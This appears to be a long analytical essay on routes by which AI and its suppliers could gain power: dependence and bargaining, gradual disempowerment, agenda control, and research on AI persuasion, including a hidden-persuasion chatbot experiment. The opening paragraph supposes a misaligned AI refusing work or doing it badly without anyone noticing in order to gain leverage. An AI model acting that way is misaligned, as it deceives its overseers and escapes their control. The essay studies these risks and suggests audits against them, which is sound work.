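When people delegate decisions to an AI, whoever can withhold its work gains power. An AI that works whenever asked cannot bargain, so ordinarily its supplier gains the power. A misaligned AI would gain it only if it could refuse the work or do it badly without anyone noticing.

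Emerson also noticed that the weaker party in a relationship often changes its own values so that the other's demands stop hurting, which he called cost reduction. The agency might come to see the software's categories of disability as natural. Its officials would then feel freer but would still depend on the supplier as much as before.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems could not run without human work and thought. If AI takes over that work, people lose the influence they had from being needed, and their votes and purchases have less influence too.

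People influence what companies produce by spending money, which most of them earn by working. Companies that insist on careful human oversight would lose business to companies that let AI decide faster, so even reluctant managers would delegate. People might get richer for a long time while deciding less and less of what the economy does, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

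The argument about culture is that ideas have so far needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful a successful ideology could be. If AI systems write and pass on most of what people read, and increasingly communicate with each other, an ideology could keep spreading even as it harmed everyone who believed it.

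States need citizens to pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues credit this need with much of the growth of public education and political rights. They compare a future state that could live on taxes from AI companies with states that live on oil revenue, which need little from taxpayers and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. AI could also replace the officials and soldiers whom even an oil state needs.

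Norway doesn't fit this comparison neatly, because it is both rich in oil and democratic. But it had a strong parliament and independent courts before it found oil in 1969, and it still taxes its workers heavily. Established institutions may therefore protect a country for some time, though we can't tell from Norway whether they would survive the loss of nearly all paid work.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an obvious remedy, taxing AI to pay everyone an income, would make people depend on the state for their living just when the state had stopped depending on them. By Emerson's rule, both changes would give the state more power over its people.

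### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of coups, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the economic part of the case fails. Wages may disappear, but people own the companies and data centres, so the income would go to human owners, and AI could invest it for them. A few people would become extremely rich and most would lose their influence. Davidson takes that danger seriously but calls it power concentration rather than gradual disempowerment.

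Davidson finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power too, unless the AI were misaligned. There are only a few dozen of them, they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them, and none of them would want it. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

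Defenders of the theory reply that ownership has value only while a state enforces it, and that the people at the top may come to rule in name only. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends them. An AI system built to serve a ministry might similarly put the ministry's interests before the minister's. The example also helps the critics, because British kings knew they were losing power. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649 and drove out James II in 1688.

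The leaders might also see the danger but fail to agree to stop it. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a researcher who helped develop the theory argues that even AI representatives completely loyal to their users might not solve collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from shared restraint but each party does better by abandoning it. If neighbouring powers in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate a treaty, or they might find cleverer ways to commit their side to threats. The researcher is unsure which would happen.

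Davidson also objects to treating delegation as a loss in itself. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an aligned AI might get them more of what they want than they could themselves. He may well be right about the results. But a society that cannot take back the decisions it has delegated has to rely on the AI staying aligned and its controllers staying well-meaning.

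Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for including plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the change, as though nobody would organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička is surely right that people would fight back, but their success would depend heavily on when they did so. Train drivers have leverage because they can stop the trains, and they lose much of it once software replaces them. Davidson's suggestion that society can deal with the problem as it emerges therefore seems too relaxed, since resistance would work best while dependence still looked harmless.

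### AI systems with official titles

Some governments have already given AI systems formal positions, though these have usually brought more publicity than authority. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister. IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* quotes his promise that decisions on public contracts would be "passed into the hands of Diella". A month later, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reported no evidence that Diella decided anything. The constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for the "virtual minister".

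Kalemi (2026), in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, still credited "Minister Diella" with presenting a new procurement model on 17 November 2026. But according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said at the presentation that the government was only now ready to start building the system and that people would go on making the decisions. He wants Diella to oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. An official who signs at the end of that process might have very little left to decide, so this work could give Diella far more power than its title ever did.

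Kazakhstan formally went further when its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, put an AI system called SKAI on its board. The fund's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as an independent member with voting rights, and *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025) reports that it can vote on strategic and financial matters. However, according to the fund's *Board of Directors*, SKAI has one of eight votes, the prime minister chairs the board, and the government chooses the members. The fund counts 79 matters that the board considered in 2025 but mentions none that SKAI's vote decided. SKAI also analyses the board's decisions since 2008, so it could be another of Dahl's chameleons, voting the way the board was going to vote anyway.

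The United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet and all federal boards from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*. Its plans for ordinary services probably matter more. Middle East AI News' *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government* reports that the government aims to put AI agents into half of government sectors and operations within two years. If clerks can no longer do that work themselves, the government will depend on the agents even if none has a seat in cabinet.

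Company boards are delegating to AI more quietly. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that directors use AI to summarise papers, rehearse meetings and challenge management, often without a formal policy. About half of directors are reviewing which decisions should stay with people, according to *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026).

### Servants who became rulers

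The Merovingian kings of the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany, let an official called the mayor of the palace run the royal household. During the seventh century the mayors gained control of royal lands, appointments and armies. One of them, Grimoald, put his own son on the throne in the 650s and was killed for it. Later mayors kept a king and ruled in his name. The scholar Einhard wrote that the last kings sat on the throne with long hair and a beard and gave ambassadors answers that others had taught them. Einhard served the family that replaced these kings, so he had reason to exaggerate. When the throne fell vacant in 737, the mayor Charles Martel left it empty. His son Pippin asked the pope whether a king without power should keep the title, and the pope said he should not. In 751 Pippin sent the last Merovingian king to a monastery and took the throne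 himself.

Sultan al-Salih Ayyub of Egypt distrusted his other troops and bought a large force of slave soldiers, known as mamluks. He died in November 1249, during a French invasion that the mamluks helped to defeat. His heir began to give the best offices to his own followers. The mamluks killed the heir in May 1250, and one of their officers soon became sultan. Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517.

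In both countries the rulers had let their alternatives disappear. The mayors still needed a century to take the throne, because other nobles would not accept a king from outside the royal family. The mamluks turned on the new sultan when he tried to replace them, which suggests that ending a dependence can be more dangerous than continuing it.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. The mayors and mamluks were ambitious people who could hold office and form alliances, while an AI system may have no ambitions and has no legal right to any office. Developers can also test and retrain a model, which no sultan could do with a soldier. The owners of an AI company resemble the mayors more closely than the AI does. But the mamluks soon quarrelled among themselves, whereas copies of one model might all act alike.

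It is also easy to pick cases where the servants won. The Köprülü family of grand viziers largely ran the Ottoman Empire for parts of the later seventeenth century but never took the throne.

### What keeps decisions in human hands

Some laws require a person to decide. According to Davison's *AI in the boardroom* (2026), South African directors who adopt an AI's output as their own decision risk losing the legal protection that normally covers their business judgements, which gives them a personal reason to think for themselves. But legislators can relax such duties. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, is taking steps towards an "AI corporation", according to Fasken's *AI in the Boardroom E5* (2026).

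Appeal rights let the people affected challenge a decision that nobody inside the agency questioned. They work slowly when people don't know they have them. Between 2013 and 2015, software at Michigan's unemployment agency accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided alone and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Many people learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, after the appeal deadline had passed. Appeals also need staff who can decide a case without the software. If 2% of the benefits agency's 10,000 daily decisions led to an appeal, the 200 appeals would occupy 40 of its 400 caseworkers.

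Keeping enough staff is the most direct protection, but it is expensive. With a second supplier, the agency would need 600 more caseworkers to cover a switch-off completely. At $80,000 each, they would cost $48 million a year, though the AI would normally do their work. The finance ministry will want to cut this spending every year, and for many years the cuts will cause no problems. A private company with competitors would find the expense even harder to justify.

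The agency also has to test its fallback. It could switch the AI off for one unannounced day every few months and count the claims that staff decide. If 400 out-of-practice caseworkers decide 3 claims each instead of 5, they will get through 1,200, and a switch-off would leave 88% of claims undecided instead of 80%. The second supplier should always handle some live claims, because an untested contract may fail when the agency needs it.

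Agencies with the same supplier could also bargain together, since a supplier that could easily do without one agency might not be able to do without forty. This is one of Emerson's four ways to correct an imbalance. The others are for the weaker party to want less, find other sources, or make itself more valuable to the stronger party.

### Signatures without control

Officials often defend an automated system by pointing out that a person signs every decision, but the signer can have formal authority without real control, as the last Merovingian kings did. If all 400 caseworkers review the AI's recommendations, each gets 25 a day, or about 19 minutes per claim in an eight-hour day, which may be enough to find a serious mistake. If managers leave the signing to 20 people, each gets 500 a day and has less than a minute per claim.

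An approval rate near 100% is a warning sign, although it could also mean that the AI is nearly always right. If the AI is wrong on 4% of claims, a reviewer who catches every mistake will approve at most 96%. A reviewer who approves 99.8% overrules only 2 claims in every 1,000, and so catches at most 2 of the 40 mistakes.

An agency that doesn't know the true error rate can add 50 deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and count how many the reviewers approve. If they approve 45, the AI is in effect making the decisions, and whoever can change how it works holds the power over claimants.

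## Trace the route through control of the agenda

A reviewer with enough time can catch a bad recommendation, but she can choose only among the options she is given. Someone can control this agenda, including the order of the options and the fallback if none is chosen, without having a vote, holding office or making threats. AI systems and their suppliers could easily do this, because people already ask AI to summarise, rank, search and draft.

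### Take it or leave it

In many American school districts, residents vote on the school budget. The superintendent proposes a figure, and if voters reject it, the law imposes a fallback, such as last year's budget or no budget. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) works out how much the agenda setter, the person who makes the proposal, can get. It assumes that there is a single vote with full turnout and no rival proposal, and that the setter knows what voters want but cannot change the fallback.

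Suppose the fallback budget is 0 and the superintendent wants 12. The median voter wants 5, and as many voters want less than that as want more. Voters prefer whichever budget is closer to their ideal. The fallback is 5 away from the median voter's ideal, so she will accept anything up to 10. The superintendent proposes 10 and wins, although a majority would have preferred 5. If the fallback were 4, it would be only 1 away from her ideal, and she would accept nothing above 6.

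In general, when the fallback q is below the median voter's ideal m, the setter can get at most 2m − q. When the fallback is at or above m, no budget above the fallback can win a majority. The formula assumes that voters dislike a budget 3 above their ideal as much as one 3 below it. Romer and Rosenthal's proof doesn't need this assumption, but without it the deciding voter may not be the median one.

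A bad fallback therefore gives the setter power. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge, and the worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one. Romer and Rosenthal also warned about "zero-base" reforms, which would make US government programmes justify their whole budgets from zero every few years. Reformers hoped to cut waste, but if legislators are unwilling to let a programme close, a fallback of zero helps the agency running it get a larger budget.

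The same reasoning applies to a ministry that uses AI to draft its budget. While the ministry still has analysts who can write a passable budget themselves, its fallback might be 4. If the ministry dismisses them, rejecting the AI's draft could leave it with no budget by the deadline. The limit then rises from 6 to 10, even though the AI has not improved. Dependence on AI advice therefore strengthens agenda control. A supplier that delivered the draft the night before the deadline could also make the fallback worse, which Romer and Rosenthal's setter cannot do.

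### The order of the votes

When a decision involves only one number and anyone can make a proposal, the median voter's ideal beats every alternative, but with several issues the order of votes can greatly affect the outcome.

Suppose three council members, one each from towns A, B and C, are dividing a fund of 100. Under the current plan each town gets 30 and a contractor gets 10. The contractor has no vote but drafts the proposals, and each member votes for whichever plan gives their own town more.

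| Stage | Town A | Town B | Town C | Contractor | Members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current plan | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 | – |
| After one vote | 31 | 31 | 0 | 38 | A and B |
| After two votes | 32 | 0 | 1 | 67 | A and C |
| After three votes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 97 | B and C |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one, yet all three towns end up with almost nothing.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a general version of this in 1976. When a group decides two or more issues by majority vote, whoever controls the order of proposals can usually lead it from any starting point to any outcome. The theorem requires that no option beats every other, which is nearly always true unless the members' ideals happen to balance each other. The person setting the agenda must know everyone's preferences and be free to keep making proposals. Members must also vote sincerely, choosing the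 option they prefer at each step without looking ahead.

Council member A would vote against the first proposal if she could see where it led. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* notes that, according to earlier theory, an agenda setter has nearly dictatorial influence over sincere voters but much less over strategic ones. It adds that this theory considered only one simple type of agenda. With the more varied agendas that Congress and committees use, the setter regains some influence over strategic voters.

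AI could make McKelvey's conditions easier to meet. A system that had read every member's emails might predict their votes better than a human clerk could, and it could search millions of possible sequences. But a real council would probably become suspicious well before the contractor's share reached 97.

### What AI puts in front of people

*Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) applies its title to automated systems that people use to exercise power by substantially determining what others may know, what they may have and what their options will be. A ministry might receive 5,000 responses to a public consultation and read an AI summary that lists five themes. A theme that the summary omits then has little chance of influencing the policy, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

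Most AI systems have less control than the school superintendent, because a user can scroll down, ask again or look elsewhere. But they can make up for this by reaching many more people. Lazar points out that a tiny effect on each voter can be decisive in an evenly divided electorate. If 10 million people vote and half support each candidate, persuading 0.5% of all voters to switch from one candidate to the other produces a margin of 100,000 votes.

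The potential audience is already large. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites Pew Research Center surveys in which about half of US adults say they use chatbots and 60% say they read the AI summaries above search results.

### Experiments on suggestions and rankings

People who write with a biased AI assistant tend to move towards its opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Participants whose assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that side as those who wrote without AI, according to Waldron (2023) in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. Their answers to a later survey moved in the same direction.

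*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In its first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some saw suggestions from an AI assistant, each about 24 words long, that all favoured testing. They ended up nearly half a point more favourable to testing on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone, or about an eighth of the scale's range. The suggestions also had a larger effect than a plain list of the same arguments.

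Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text, though people who refuse every suggestion may differ from the rest in other ways. A second experiment, with 1,097 people and topics such as fracking and the death penalty, found a similar shift from the opinions participants had given weeks earlier. Most participants did not think the assistant had influenced them. The study measured only short-term effects, so the shift may fade.

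An assistant can influence people without persuading them to accept ideas they disagree with. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could choose only from the ideas the assistant offered. The paper describes the same kind of influence that the housing minister's shortlist illustrates, though its evidence is not strictly causal.

Rankings can have similar effects. In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, who used a search engine that put pages favouring one candidate at the top. Support for that candidate rose by 20% or more in several experiments. A 20% rise here means, for example, an increase from 50 supporters in every 100 people to 60. In the experiment during India's 2014 election, the rise was about half as large.

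None of these experiments involved officials making real decisions. Officials have colleagues who may disagree and files they can check, so the effects on them might be smaller. But they may use the same assistant every day for years, and nobody has run an experiment that long.

### Chatbots before the 2026 midterms

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search tools. The test covered 63 close races and took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). In an October sample, about 14% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and about 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

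The error rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web.

The test shows that AI reaches voters and makes mistakes, but not that any company wanted to change who won. A wrong registration deadline can stop supporters of either party from voting, and old web pages are enough to explain many of these errors. Mistakes can still affect some groups more than others without anyone intending it. The tools failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

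Omissions are harder to notice than errors, and an audit that counts only false statements will miss them. In early 2026 States United collected 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in three states and found no factual errors. But when asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates 88.9% of the time. Arizona accounted for most of the gaps, because it had at least nine declared candidates and filing was still open. This again looks like a technical limit, but being left out still puts a candidate at a disadvantage, whatever the reason.

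### Stalin as General Secretary

In April 1922 the Communist Party's Central Committee made Joseph Stalin its General Secretary. Other Soviet leaders regarded the job as mostly administrative. The Secretariat assigned thousands of party workers to posts and prepared the papers for meetings of the Politburo, the small committee that ran the country.

The historian Robert Daniels called the result a "circular flow of power". The Secretariat influenced who became a provincial party secretary. Provincial secretaries influenced who went to party congresses, and the congresses elected the Central Committee, which chose the party's leaders, including the General Secretary. In December 1925 Stalin's rivals Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev challenged him at a congress and lost by 559 votes to 65. Nearly all their support came from Leningrad, where Zinoviev controlled the party organisation.

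Stalin and his allies also controlled what came up for discussion. From 1924 all the Politburo members except Leon Trotsky, along with one ally from outside the Politburo, met privately to settle questions before the official meetings. Lenin had dictated a letter recommending Stalin's removal as General Secretary. In May 1924, after Lenin's death, the leaders had it read to separate groups of congress delegates, so the full congress never debated it. Zinoviev and Kamenev, who then saw Trotsky as the greater threat, helped Stalin keep his post.

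Historians disagree about how much the post explains Stalin's rise. James Harris, who studied the party's archives, argues that the Secretariat had too much work to build a network of personally loyal officials, and that provincial secretaries supported Stalin largely because he protected them from local rivals. Stephen Kotkin gives the post much more weight and questions whether Lenin dictated the letter. Stalin's policies were popular with many party members, which helped him, as did his opponents' serious mistakes. He also had a vote in the Politburo, so he was never purely an agenda setter.

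Even on Harris's account, influence over appointments mattered because the people whose careers depended on Stalin also chose the congress delegates. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a setter who can replace some voters can move the median. If the median moves from 5 to 7 while the fallback stays at 4, the limit on what the setter can get passed rises from 6 to 10. An AI system that draws up promotion shortlists could therefore gain more lasting influence than one that drafts budgets, particularly if the people it helps to promote later decide whether to keep using it.

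### What weakens an agenda setter

Open amendment ends the setter's monopoly. If any member can propose a budget of 5, the superintendent's proposal of 10 will lose to it. But if every member uses the same AI to draft an amendment, an option missing from the original proposal may be missing from all the amendments too. Amendments also take time, and with several issues they can keep replacing one another without a final decision. Romer and Rosenthal concede that a controlled agenda at least always produces a decision.

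Rival sources help if they are independent. They are also the right standard against which to judge chatbots, because voters without a chatbot do not have perfect information. Few voters would spend hours researching candidates at a county office, notes the political scientist Yamil Velez, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Velez thinks current AI tools probably favour the more vocal candidates, but that they are becoming more accurate. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots tested by journalists debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time.

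A well-designed AI tool can even make voters harder to steer. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, some of whom used an AI guide based on nonpartisan data. Compared with voters who used their usual sources, those who used the guide chose candidates who more closely matched their own policy preferences.

The right to reject a draft and ask for another helps an official by improving her fallback. Suppose she wants a budget of 5 and can get a new draft at exactly 5, but the delay is as bad for her as a budget 1 unit off target. She will then accept at most 6 today. If the deadline is close and the delay is as bad as being 3 units off, she will accept up to 8. The right helps her little if every new draft also comes back at 10, or if she doesn't know which option to ask for. Repeated votes can also help the setter.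 *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) analyses how a setter can exploit a series of elections.

Warning people that an assistant may be biased is easy but unreliable. Warnings made no difference in Williams-Ceci's study, whether people received them before or after writing. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, by contrast, found that warned participants picked up less of the AI's bias in three experiments on classification tasks. But in one of them, the warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was still advising them.

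Outside audits can find patterns that no single user would notice. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that auditing has to be continuous. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this is feasible. It put more than 12,000 election questions to 12 models almost daily for four months in 2024. A single test can quickly go out of date. Partway through the States United study, for example, Google's AI search began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links. Auditors also need to test many kinds of account because, as Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, chatbots may answer different users differently.

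### Looking for options that never appeared

The usual error in tracing this route is to look only at decisions taken, which is what Bachrach and Baratz complained of. A record of the housing minister's choices omits the rent-control proposals that never reached her shortlist.

A separate team can look for missing options by making its own list from the same source material before it sees the AI's. Suppose the AI finds 12 workable housing measures, the team finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. Four of the team's measures are missing from the AI's list. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many workable measures exist in total, 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20, by a method biologists use to count animals. The two lists contain 16 different measures, so about 4 more may be missing from both. This assumes that the lists are independent. If the team uses a similar AI model, both lists will tend to miss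 the same measures, and the estimate will be too low.

The ministry can also test whether the AI is leaving out a particular policy. It could submit 20 proposals of similar quality, 10 of which include rent control. If the AI shortlists six proposals and none include rent control, a random choice of six would do the same only about once in 185 tries. The AI might still have a good reason, such as legal risk, but the minister could ask for it and decide whether she agrees. Officials can also shuffle the shortlist to see whether the minister tends to choose whichever proposal is listed first.

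These tests require the ministry to keep the original proposals and the AI's instructions as well as the final shortlist. To find proposals that nobody submitted, an assessor also has to ask tenants' groups, landlords and junior officials what they would have proposed if they had thought it might be considered.

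## Trace the route through persuasion

A persuader changes what people think of the options they can see, whereas someone who controls the agenda can leave an option out. Researchers have measured persuasion better than any other route, because they can pay thousands of people to talk with a chatbot and record their opinions before and after. AI is extremely persuasive in those experiments, but much less so when people use it for their own purposes.

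For persuasion to bring power, people have to pay attention, change their minds and stay convinced until they vote, sign or spend. Enough of them have to do this to change who governs or what a government does.

### What AI can do in a conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports what is probably the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion. In them, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated the statement again. The leading models of early 2025 moved opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. Someone who moves from 30 to 40 still disagrees, so this result doesn't mean that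 9 to 12% of people changed sides.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. What developers did to a model after that training could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size differed by over 3 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would persuade the participant most, and sent that one. This raised a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o. Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Information about the participant added less than 1 point.

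So almost anyone with a downloaded model could build a strong persuader, and the owners of the biggest models would not have a monopoly on persuasion. What these persuaders say might not be truthful, though. The team checked 466,769 factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

People may hold firmer views about candidates than about policies. Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested this in a 2025 paper in *Nature*, using chatbots that argued for a candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,000 people took part in the US. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). In Canada and Poland, chatbots that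 argued for a participant's less favoured candidate produced shifts of about 10 points. The political scientist Lisa Argyle points out in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that people felt warmer towards the opposing candidate but did not change their view of their own. Many of them might therefore have voted the same way.

The largest shift came on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Smithsonian Magazine reports a shift of 10 to 14 points, compared with about 4.5 for a professional video advertisement on a policy issue. Scientific American reports that, across countries and models, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others.

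### AI against champion debaters

An advertisement is an easy rival to beat. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI against skilled people in 18,978 text conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours at the researchers' expense and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI beat every group:

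| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The lead might also shrink in a spoken conversation or a short letter, because neither has room for 37 claims. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, and the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no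 relation to whether people felt the persuader had made things up.

Changing an opinion is different from getting someone to act. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Giving people facts about the issue was the most effective method for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but it increased signing mainly among people who did. AI may therefore be most useful for getting supporters to do something as easy as signing a petition in a paid survey.

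### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these participants had agreed to talk with a persuader. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for ordinary things and its owner has a hidden agenda.

The researchers built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight. For 1,422 people, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue against the person's views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The assistant was to argue in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject was relevant. Another 1,106 people used an unmodified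 assistant. The remaining 632 also did, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The researchers chose this issue because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs and money.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.05 points on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations), while one open conversation moved them by 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations). If the answers had been votes on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. The hidden campaign would have shifted it by about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

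The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to influence never saw a mention. This was despite payments of $4 for every week with at least ten conversations, and a news story and suggested topics that the researchers added to create more openings. The rarity of mentions does not fully explain the small effect, because the estimate was still only 0.068 among people who received the argument because of the hidden instruction. A typical hidden mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

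Users also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it just as much during the trial. A company that pushed harder would be easier to catch. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

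Timing explains part of the tenfold gap between hidden and open persuasion. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but some people in the hidden group had last seen the argument weeks earlier. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months after their conversations with AI persuaders, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded as much, it would fall from 0.36 to 0.05 (0.36 × 0.14), close to the effect of the hidden campaign. Velez and colleagues had planned a later survey that could have tested this, but dropped it because the hidden effect was so small.

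The experiment also covered only one issue and used only a short, restrained instruction. It can't show what a company could do by training a model to persuade or steering it towards biased sources. But people would probably be harder to persuade on an issue that divides the parties, such as abortion.

### A persuasion funnel

A campaign that wants open conversations has to find people willing to have them. In August 2026 *Science* reported that 73 in 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI. The figure comes from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* by Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), who ran an advertisement on Meta, the company that owns Facebook, offering people $1 to chat with a bot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. That 0.88% measures the response to one advertisement,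 not how many people would ever discuss politics with an AI, since most people scroll past any advertisement. The payment and the university's name probably raised the response.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 midterms whose chatbot got replies from 1.7% of the voters it texted.

The number of votes a campaign gains is then

votes = voters reached × share who talk × share who change sides × share of that change that lasts

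In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, one conversation raised support for a policy on college fees for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. About 38% of the effect therefore lasted, which fits the 36–42% that remained after a month in the 2025 experiments with 19 models. For a million voters, the funnel looks like this:

| Stage | Rate | Via the paid advertisement | Via text messages |
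|---|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | – | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Start a conversation | 0.88% or 1.7% | 8,800 | 17,000 |
| Change sides at first | 13% | 1,150 | 2,210 |
| Still changed after five weeks | 38% of those | 440 | 850 |

These estimates are generous. Some people who replied to the texts may only have told the bot to stop. The 13% comes from paid volunteers discussing a policy, while most voters care more about a candidate's party than about a policy.

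The funnel could still be worthwhile if it were cheap. Whether it is cheaper than video advertising depends on how well each works outside experiments. Chen and colleagues estimate that AI costs $48–74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. They assume that chatbots are as effective in real life as in the experiment, while video advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect, the lowest guess from the 12 experts they asked. With the median guess of 14%, video advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and AI would be seven to ten times as expensive.

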